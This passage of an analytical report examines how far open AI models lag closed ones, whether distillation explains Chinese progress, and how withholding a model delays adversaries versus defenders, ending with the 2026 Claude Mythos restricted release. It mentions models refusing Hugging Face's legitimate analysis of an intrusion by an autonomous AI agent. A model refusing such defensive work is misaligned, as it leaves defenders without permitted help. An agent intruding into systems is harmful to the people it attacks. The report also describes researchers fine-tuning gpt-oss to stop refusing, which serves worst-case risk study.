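| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI | Open and closed models, average since 2023 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | ECI | Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI | Open and closed models, average since January | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
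| Private and public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8 private, 9 public | Dates when open and closed models first passed the same score | 8 to 10 months on private, 4 to 6 on public |
| CAISI | Mid-2026 | Its own set | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks | Two open models and earlier closed ones | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking version of the ECI | GLM-5.3 and earlier closed models | 6 to 7 months |
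| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro and earlier closed models | 93 days |

The rise in Epoch AI's estimate from "around 3 months" to four months does not show that the gap grew. The earlier estimate averaged the lag over score levels instead of days, and four months lies well inside its interval. The gap had also varied a lot. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 was rated level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

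The seven-month gap between the US and China was measured over nearly the same years as the three-month gap between open and closed models. It is longer partly because some of the best early open models were American. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI also used a stricter rule for the US-China comparison, treating two models as equal only if they were within one ECI point.

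### How one model can be one month behind, or seven

Even for a single model, the measured lag can depend on the benchmark. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, scaling01 found Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind closed models. On the same firm's Progress Index, Raschka found it 95 days behind when its weights came out. On the ECI, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. scaling01 considers the Intelligence Index a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability, because more than half of its weight goes to short programming jobs and tasks for agents.

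With GLM-5.3, the measured lag depends even more clearly on the tests used. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Across a wider set of hacking tests, however, Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind.

Developers can do better on a public benchmark by training on similar tasks, or by adjusting a model until it scores well. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because the results directly affect its share price. He adds in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. This would help explain why open models' lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks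 as on public ones. The real difference may be smaller, since testers often run open models through outside hosting services to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured service can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some FrontierMath problems, which may have helped closed models.

Open models also seem to be further behind on long tasks. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It then had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

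Finally, all these lags run from release to release, and developers may wait for different lengths of time before releasing a finished model:

published lag = real lag + follower's wait − leader's wait

Suppose a closed developer tests a finished model for three months before releasing it, and an open developer releases one after a week. If the open model comes out four months after the closed one, the gap between their completion dates is almost seven months. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably waits days while OpenAI and Anthropic wait months, and that this difference is likely the largest reason Chinese developers appear to keep up. There is some evidence of the American delay. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

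Axios reported in August 2026 that some American laboratories were slowing their releases because of security risks while Chinese laboratories went ahead with theirs. The gap between released models can therefore shrink even if the laboratories that are behind don't speed up. This measure also leaves out models that a laboratory never releases, although its staff may use them to build its next model.

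### What a lag means in task length

Four months sounds short, but AI is improving fast. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model that is four months behind therefore has a time horizon shorter by a factor of:

2^(4 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 2.2

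If the best closed model can do tasks that take a person 24 hours, the best open model can do tasks that take a person about 11 hours.

| Lag | Closed model's horizon ÷ open model's | Open model's horizon if the closed model's is 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 13 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 11 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 6 hours |
| 10 months | 6.9 | 3.5 hours |

If horizons doubled only every seven months, a four-month lag would make closed models' horizons just 1.5 times as long as those of open models. So when progress speeds up, open models can fall further behind in capability even if the lag in months stays the same.

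The calculation assumes that a lag on a general index also applies to long software tasks, which may understate how far open models trail on those tasks. METR found that a November 2025 version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 could do tasks of about an hour, roughly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released more than eight months earlier. The corresponding lag on the ECI was less than seven months.

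### Why a steady lag says little about any release

A lag that holds steady for years is no better evidence of how much the leaders' releases sped up open developers than a single measurement of the lag. It would stay at four months if open developers learned everything from those releases, or if they started four months late, learned nothing from the releases, and improved at the same rate as the leaders.

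Distillation, in which followers train their models on the answers of leaders' models, is a useful test of how much a publication decision matters because it usually depends on the leader's decision to offer hosted access. If distillation accounts for most of the followers' progress, then each time a leader opens hosted access, it speeds them up considerably. If it accounts for little, a leader that restricts access loses customers and delays its rivals only slightly.

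### The dispute over distillation

In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, a US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic had made a similar argument in early 2026, when it accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's answers. It wrote that competitors could use distillation to acquire powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". It counted over 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax.

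Lambert estimated in Interconnects that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. The open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of similar data. Lambert thought the larger amount could meaningfully improve post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. He considered DeepSeek's share too small to matter.

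Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's open models. A former Alibaba engineer explained that a team can save the answer to an expensive query to an American model and reuse it for training. The documents leave little doubt that distillation is common, but they don't show how many months it saved.

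Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert agrees and gives GLM-5.3 as his main example. Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed the improvement entirely to more post-training, with more computing and more varied environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. As with R1, Claude's answers can't replace the model's own attempts in this kind of training. Lambert has also heard that Chinese developers are buying environments from the same American data companies that supply the leading US laboratories. If so, some know-how is spreading through purchases that publication decisions don't control.

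Lambert's argument leaves room for some distillation, because a stronger model can grade a weaker model's attempts even if it can't make them for it. Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against written criteria. Lambert thought DeepSeek was only experimenting and was very unlikely to have done this in a live training run. He warned that training on another model's answers sometimes makes the student worse, and he doubted that anyone could easily measure the benefit as a time gap.

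The official's claim is about why the gap narrowed, not how much distillation helps. If distillation saved Chinese developers three months in both 2024 and 2026, it would have helped them but would explain none of the narrowing. To explain it, distillation must have become more useful to followers over time, relative to everything else that changed. This is possible, since Lambert thinks Claude's skill at long tasks has made it a better teacher than earlier versions were.

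It is also unclear whether the gap narrowed. On AISI's hacking tasks, open models were six to ten months behind for most of 2025 and four to seven months behind in mid-2026. Raschka's figures for the lag at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But in the comparison of private and public benchmarks, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and had grown since. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

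scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for unnatural acceleration. On the Intelligence Index, Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, although they had fewer chips. The timing fits the official's account, but scaling01 didn't think much of the method. Catching up is easier than leading, and the two fastest Chinese laboratories may simply have been lucky. They may also have tuned their models to the index.

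On this evidence, distillation helped, but it hasn't been shown to be the main cause. Lambert's explanation based on release dates is at least as plausible for 2026, and it doesn't require followers to have become any faster.

### Own ideas, copied ideas and copied answers

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to separate the sources of the followers' progress. It started from the fact that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A developer with a tenth of the computing power can keep up only by using it about ten times as efficiently. An improvement that both sides adopt doesn't help it catch up, because the tenfold difference remains. Epoch AI therefore asked which of three sources of progress helps followers more than leaders.

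First, followers can narrow the gap with their own innovations. A shortage of chips gives them a reason to try risky ideas that save computing, and some of these ideas are good, such as DeepSeek's GRPO. But researchers need a lot of computing to find out which ideas work, some methods save more in larger training runs, and the richest laboratories can pay more for talent. Epoch AI thought innovation probably favours the leaders, who also came up with most of the major advances, including reasoning models.

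Followers can also copy the leaders' ideas, by hiring their staff, hearing gossip or working from published hints. This may be quick, as it was after o1, but even a follower that understood a new model on its release day would need perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more of their computing for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed their need for experiments. Leaders copy too, especially from open models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on top of Chinese models. Epoch AI doubted that copied ideas could make up for a tenfold difference.

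Training on the leaders' outputs was the only source that it thought clearly favours followers. It found three pieces of evidence about the size of the saving:

- When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers, they matched models with several times as much initial training on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the saving was a hundredfold or more.
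- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit for this case.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models that OpenAI distilled them from, judging by their speed. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

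These savings are hard to compare because one is in tokens and another in parameters. Under the approximation used for GPT-3's training compute, a sixfold cut in either reduces training compute sixfold if the other stays the same. This excludes the compute used to run the teacher. The large difference between GPQA and MATH suggests that the saving depends heavily on the skill.

Epoch AI listed four caveats about distillation. Small models can learn only a limited amount from a larger one. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into models of different sizes, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on GPQA and the one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, particularly in recalling facts. Leaders can keep their best models private, which prevents followers from distilling them. Followers also still have to do their own reinforcement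 learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation narrows the tenfold difference several times over but doesn't close it. That would make distillation the most important of the three sources for catching up, which partly supports the US official. But Epoch AI compared only ways to make up for a lack of chips, and not other reasons for a short published lag, such as the leaders' longer waits before release.

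### From a compute saving to months

Suppose distillation lets a developer build a model with a third of the computing it would otherwise need. Without it, the developer would have had to wait until it could do three times as much with its chips, either by getting more of them or by using them more efficiently. The time saved is then:

months saved = 12 × log(*S*) ÷ log(*G*)

*S* is the compute saving, and *G* is the factor by which the developer's effective computing grows each year, counting both more chips and better methods. The table uses three possible growth rates:

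| Compute saving | Growth of 4 times a year | 10 times a year | 30 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.5 months | 2.1 months | 1.4 months |
| 3 times | 9.5 months | 5.7 months | 3.9 months |
| 6 times | 15.5 months | 9.3 months | 6.3 months |

A "several-fold" saving could therefore mean four months or more than a year. With a threefold saving and tenfold growth, a follower now four months behind would have been almost ten months behind without distillation.

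Distillation saves much less time if it only reduces the computing needed for one stage of training. Suppose that stage uses a tenth of the developer's computing and distillation cuts it to a third. The developer then needs 93% of the original total, which saves about 11 days at tenfold annual growth. The two calculations differ because the first assumes that the teacher's answers make the whole model as good as one trained with three times the computing, while the second assumes that the developer could have made equally good training data itself with more computing.

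Controlled training runs would help to decide between them. A researcher could train models of several sizes from the same starting point, with and without the stronger model's outputs, and test them on a wide range of private benchmarks. The difference in the computing that the two groups need to reach the same score would give *S*. The models trained without those outputs should get the best available substitute, such as answers from an older or open model, because a developer that lost access would use that. Comparing against models that get no such data would exaggerate the saving.

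To apply the result to a real developer, an analyst would also need that developer's records. Anthropic can count how many exchanges a rival had with Claude, but only the rival knows how many of the answers it used and in which model. The records would also show how fast the rival's computing capacity was growing and whether the project was waiting for chips. If it was waiting for programmers to finish the training software, needing less compute may not have made the release any earlier. The analyst should also compare the dates when models finished training, since release dates include any wait after training.

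If a leader stopped serving some developers but not similar ones, an analyst could use the change as a natural experiment and compare how quickly the two groups improved afterwards. But the developers that lost access might switch to another teacher model. According to Epoch AI, comparisons of the words models tend to use suggest that DeepSeek at some point switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of losing one of several teacher models, which could be close to zero even if distillation as a whole saves a follower many months.

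## Modelling who a withheld model delays

How much withholding a model delays someone depends on which substitutes they can get and how soon. A developer that loses one teacher model and finds another barely slows down, and the same applies to anyone who wants the withheld model for an attack or a defence.

### Compared with what is already available

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk of misuse they add beyond that from closed models and older technology such as web search. A model that describes a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same information. Under their framework, an analyst specifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of extra risk from open models, asks how easily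 people could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. On their own, those six could not show that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also made two preliminary assessments. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for security flaws, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, and many of these models ran on a phone.

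The judgement about security flaws dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Open models have become much better at hacking since then, so somebody would have to repeat the assessment before relying on it now. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that the framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks.

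OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it asked two questions. Could attackers train the model further until it reached the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking? And would the release significantly advance what open models could do in biology? (In biology, a model at the High level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.)

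In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker who had technical skill and over a million dollars' worth of computing but lacked the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another on 264 hacking exercises. For comparison, they tested three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

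In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, but on most tests some existing open model scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser. On further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, the retrained version averaged 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with browsing. In hacking, no version of gpt-oss outscored o3, and every model failed all the simulated network attacks unless it received hints. OpenAI answered no to both questions, though Wallace and colleagues said the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models.

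These margins are rough, since some of the intervals are several points wide. The researchers also retrained only their own model, so they underestimated what an attacker could get out of the rival ones and probably overestimated gpt-oss's lead. The available substitutes changed during the work, because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio finished its analysis. A lead of 3 to 5 points matters little if another developer releases an equally good open model next month and much more if nobody does for two years, and the tests could not show which would happen.

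### Small increases that add up

Each release also raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose each new open model increases the risk of some kind of attack by 5%, compared with the models already available. No reviewer sees more than a 5% increase, but after 15 releases the risk has more than doubled.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. With post-AI baselines, each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about open-weight releases like their own.

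Some other industries set absolute limits on risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable in the British nuclear industry, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers instead compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models or their competitors' models.

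Comparison with competitors can also weaken a developer's own precautions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' safety policies referred to such comparisons. OpenAI's policy, for example, let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that the overall risk did not rise meaningfully and OpenAI's safeguards stayed stronger than the rival's.

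Williams and colleagues pointed out that total misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using both. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, would still increase with the number of people exposed. They compared the developers to the owners of five asbestos mines who had all employed the same worker, where exposure at any two mines was enough to cause cancer. Each owner could argue that taking precautions would have changed nothing, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

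The mines are another case of overdetermination, like the two simultaneous proofs of Parisi's conjecture. The accumulation objection is a good reason for somebody to track the total risk, but it does not make the marginal comparison wrong. A developer acting alone still needs to know what its own release would change. A government, or several developers who could all hold back together, should also compare today's risk with the risk before any of the models existed.

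### A waiting time for each actor

A comparison with existing models covers the substitutes available on one day. If an actor does not have a substitute yet, the effect of withholding depends on how long it would take to get one. Daniel Commey modelled this wait in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

The model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence agencies and organised criminals, can pursue a substitute if the developer withholds its own model. Opportunistic adversaries misuse a model mainly when it is easy to get. Defenders include the many people and organisations that maintain software. In the simplest version, each actor gets an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant hazard rate *λ*. As with the rediscovery of software flaws, the average wait is one divided by the rate:

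expected delay = 1 ÷ *λ*

chance of still having no substitute after *t* years = exp(−*λt*)

If the developer released the model, everyone would have it at once. At a later time *t*, the release has therefore added something only for actors who would still have had no substitute. If the model's usefulness to an actor is *q*:

average capability added at time *t* = *q* × exp(−*λt*)

Commey assumed, purely as an illustration, that sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at a rate of 0.70. At a rate of 0.95, the chance of finding a substitute within a year is 61%, not 95%, because the rate applies only to actors who are still waiting.

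| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Expected delay | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Median delay | 0.73 years | 0.99 years |
| Still no substitute after 6 months | 62% | 70% |
| Still no substitute after 1 year | 39% | 50% |
| Still no substitute after 2 years | 15% | 25% |

On average, withholding the model delays defenders about four and a half months longer than it delays sophisticated adversaries. Commey calls this "access inversion" and proves that, with constant rates, it happens whenever the adversaries' rate is higher than the defenders'. If the model is equally useful to both groups, a release also adds more to the defenders' capability at every later date. The rates quantify part of the Goldilocks zone, since an actor who would soon have the capability anyway gains little from publication.

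Individual delays vary far more than these averages do. Even if we knew the adversaries' rate was exactly 0.95, the 90% interval for the delay would run from about three weeks to just over three years, and defenders would have a 42% chance of getting a substitute first.

### What closing one route buys

An adversary may have several ways to get a substitute, such as stealing the weights, distilling a hosted model or waiting for another developer's release. If these routes are independent and the adversary takes whichever opens first, their rates add:

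*λ* = *λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + *λ*₃ + …

Commey gives no rates for separate routes, so the table splits the 0.95 in an invented way.

| Route | Rate per year | Expected delay if only this route closes | Gain from closing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading another developer's open model | 0.45 | 24.0 months | 11.4 months |
| Distilling the hosted model | 0.25 | 17.1 months | 4.5 months |
| Building a model independently | 0.15 | 15.0 months | 2.4 months |
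| Stealing the weights | 0.10 | 14.1 months | 1.5 months |
| All routes open | 0.95 | 12.6 months if none closes | |

The developer cannot stop others from releasing open models, but it can make distillation and theft harder. If it prevented both, the remaining rate would be 0.60 and the expected delay would rise by 7.4 months to 20 months. This is more than the sum of the gains from preventing each alone, which is 6 months.

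The delay gained by closing one route depends on which others remain open. Preventing theft adds only 1.5 months when all the other routes are open. If the adversary could neither download an open model nor distil the hosted one, preventing theft would lengthen the expected delay from 48 months to 80. Better security at one laboratory may therefore achieve little if good open models are about to appear, and a great deal otherwise.

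These gains are too large if the adversary moves its staff and money to the remaining routes.

### Why a longer delay for defenders does not settle the matter

Access inversion compares only two of the three groups, so it does not justify release on its own. Opportunistic adversaries, the third group, have few ways to get a substitute, so their rate is close to zero and a release gives them nearly all of the model's usefulness, even years later.

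Suppose that one unit of capability lets defenders prevent $100 million of harm. It lets sophisticated adversaries cause $80 million of harm and opportunistic ones $30 million. Releasing a model with *q* = 1 for everyone then has these effects on the harm at the one-year mark:

harm prevented: 0.50 × 100 = $50 million

harm caused: 0.39 × 80 + 1.00 × 30 = $61 million

The release does more harm than good, although defenders gain more capability from it than sophisticated adversaries do. If opportunistic adversaries could cause only $10 million of harm, the release would do more good than harm. Commey also includes a one-off cost for open weights, because nobody can recall the copies if they turn out to be more dangerous than expected.

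The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey sets *q* at 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With these values, the release adds more to the adversaries' capability for the first seven months and more to the defenders' after that.

Defenders may need longer to put the model to use, because a software patch protects people only after it has been tested and installed. Running a model can also be difficult. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, far more than a small defender is likely to have. If adversaries can use released weights at once but defenders need nine months, the release saves adversaries 12.6 months on average and defenders only about 10.

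Defenders can be the faster group. In one of Commey's examples, their rate is 1.5 and the adversaries' is 0.2, so a release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' capability as to the defenders' after a year. An adversary may instead already have an adequate substitute. Withholding the model then denies it to defenders without slowing that adversary, so the developer would need another reason to withhold it, such as keeping it from opportunistic users.

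A developer can also give selected defenders the model first and release it to everyone later, much as a software vendor gets a protected period in Arora, Telang and Xu's model. (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, treat the timing of such a release as a game.) For this to work, defenders have to finish deploying their protection before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. With *μ* for the defenders' deployment rate and *τ* for the length of the window in years:

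chance of a head start = *μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

At Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5 a year, a three-month window gives defenders a 42% chance of a head start, and a one-year window gives them 70%. Extending the window further never raises the chance above 72%. A long window also doesn't make up for slow deployment. If defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 a year and the adversary's rate is 4, a one-year window gives defenders only an 11% chance.

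### Rates that change over time

A constant rate implies that an adversary who has sought a substitute for two years is no closer to having one than an adversary who started yesterday. This describes model-building poorly, because building a model takes months even when everything goes well. The rate should also rise as training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an "access effect", in which better methods reduce the computing needed for a capability, so actors with progressively smaller budgets reach it over time.

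Suppose the adversaries' rate instead starts at zero and rises steadily, with the same average delay of 1.05 years:

| Time since the decision to withhold | No substitute yet, constant rate | No substitute yet, rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% | 96% |
| 1 year | 39% | 49% |
| 2 years | 15% | 6% |

If the rising rate is more realistic, assuming the constant rate underestimates the effect of withholding for the first 16 months and overestimates it later. The difference matters most to a developer considering a delay of a few months, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

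### Shared shocks

Adding rates gives the right total only if the routes are independent. One event can open several routes at once, as when OpenAI's announcement of o1 encouraged many developers to build reasoning models. *Impact of dependence on some multivariate risk indicators* (2015), which is about allocating capital against risks, gives formulas for the case where one shock can end two waiting times.

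Suppose an adversary is waiting for either of two developers to release an open model. An analyst studies each developer separately and estimates a rate of 0.475 for both, which adds up to 0.95. But 0.30 of each rate comes from the same possible event, the publication of a method that both would adopt at once. The rest, 0.175, is each developer's own. The correct total is then:

0.175 + 0.175 + 0.30 = 0.65

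The analyst has counted the shared event twice. The expected delay from withholding is 18.5 months instead of 12.6, so the analyst underestimates it by about six months. The correlation between the two developers' dates is 0.30 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.46.

The same shock can reach both adversaries and defenders, since both can download the same open model. Suppose such releases account for 0.60 per year of each group's rate. The expected delays remain 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 for defenders, but the average time during which adversaries have a substitute and defenders do not falls from 9.9 months to 5.7. In Commey's full model, a large gap in capability does disproportionate damage, so assuming that the two groups obtain substitutes independently probably exaggerates the harm from access inversion.

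### Partial substitutes

Commey also treats access as all or nothing, although a substitute may be good enough for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a whole attack. If an adversary already has a model that is 70% as useful as the withheld one, a release adds only the other 30% until a full substitute arrives. After a year, the release adds about 12% of the withheld model's usefulness on average, instead of the 39% implied by all-or-nothing access.

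Defenders can have partial access too. In July 2026, Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems by an autonomous AI agent. The company first tried leading models through commercial services, which its staff could use for most purposes, but the models refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then completed the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much GLM-5.2 contributed to the investigation.

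### How little is known about the rates

Nobody has measured the rate for adversaries or defenders. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, but that figure is the gap between release dates. A particular actor may need much longer to put an open model to use, or may already have stolen a better one. Commey lists six unmeasured inputs to the model, including how long each group would take to get a substitute, how long defenders need to turn access into protection, and how many attackers would act only after a public release.

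Better records would improve the estimates only slowly. If an analyst recorded ten waits that averaged 12 months, and the rate was constant, the 90% confidence interval for the true average would be 7.6 to 22 months. A single wait of 12 months would give an interval from 4 months to almost 20 years. To show that adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, if the true rates are 0.95 and 0.70, the analyst would need about 60 recorded waits from each group. Commey examined the dates of five model releases and said that the dates could not be used to estimate rates.

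### How the ranking depends on the chosen ranges

Commey also built the rates into a larger model that adds up the benefits and harms of four policies:

- controlled access, in which the developer decides who may use the model;
- a period of access for selected defenders, followed by public release;
- open weights with safeguards, which experts can remove but which deter some casual misuse;
- open weights with minimal restrictions.

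With the baseline numbers, the best option was to give defenders 1.72 years of early access, slightly ahead of releasing the weights immediately with safeguards. Controlled access was clearly worse than either. But 1.72 years is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so the result is not a recommendation for a window of that length.

Commey then varied 13 of the inputs, trying 2,048 combinations within chosen ranges, and repeated this with narrower and wider ranges.

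| Set of ranges | Adversaries' rate ÷ defenders' rate | Controlled access best | Minimally restricted weights best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.60 to 2.20 | 7.7% of combinations | 0.5% |
| Reference | 0.30 to 3.00 | 18.3% | 6.8% |
| Wide | 0.15 to 4.00 | 32.3% | 10.6% |

Controlled access was best about four times as often with the wide ranges as with the narrow ones. Open weights with safeguards was best most often in all three sets of ranges, but in the wide set the margin over controlled access was only 33.4% to 32.3%. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is best, because nobody knows how likely each combination of inputs is.

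The amount of opportunistic misuse affected the results more than the adversaries' speed did. With the reference ranges, controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% in the quarter with the most. It was best in 25% of combinations in the quarter where adversaries found substitutes slowest and 13% in the quarter where they found them fastest. A developer that knew exactly how long withholding would delay each group would still have to estimate how much harm casual users would do with the public weights.

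## Claude Mythos in 2026: a restricted release observed as it happened

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic tried one of the policies in Commey's model, early access for selected defenders. It announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. The language model could find flaws in software and build working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) with little human help. Eleven outside partners in Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, received it to check their own code and open-source software. About 40 other organisations also received it. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Anthropic also gave the testers up to $100 million of free use.

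| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Launch partners already use the model, and news of it leaks |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and gives it to trusted partners |
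| By September 17 | Z.ai has released GLM-5.3's weights |

Fable 5 came with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained at the launch.

OpenAI also restricted its most capable hacking model. In April, Axios reported, citing one unnamed source, that OpenAI was finalising a model similar to Mythos for a small set of companies. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that, by mid-May, outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. OpenAI must have started this work before April 7, so Anthropic's announcement did not cause it.

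### Public results, private access

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview's weights and general access to the model, but disclosed that it existed and what it could do. Within a week, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. It also completed AISI's simulated 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

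Any competitor could read these results. After o1, several laboratories seem to have moved chips and staff to reasoning models on the strength of results alone. If Mythos had a similar effect, Anthropic slowed down people who wanted to use such a model but sped up developers who could build one. OpenAI had little to learn because its own model was nearly ready. Z.ai may have learned more, but it has not disclosed when it decided to train GLM-5.3 for security work.

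Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company needed to talk publicly so that the security industry could prepare. Complete secrecy would have defeated that purpose and been hard to keep with dozens of organisations using the model.

The effect of the restriction depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. Graham said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. A public release on April 7 is therefore a useful comparison for a policymaker, but it probably would not have happened without the restriction. Anthropic might instead have kept the model for its own staff until it had safeguards ready.

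### Six to eighteen months

Graham expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities within 6 to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. Lambert's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* also gives 6 to 18 months as the usual delay between a capability appearing inside a closed laboratory and someone reproducing it in an open model.

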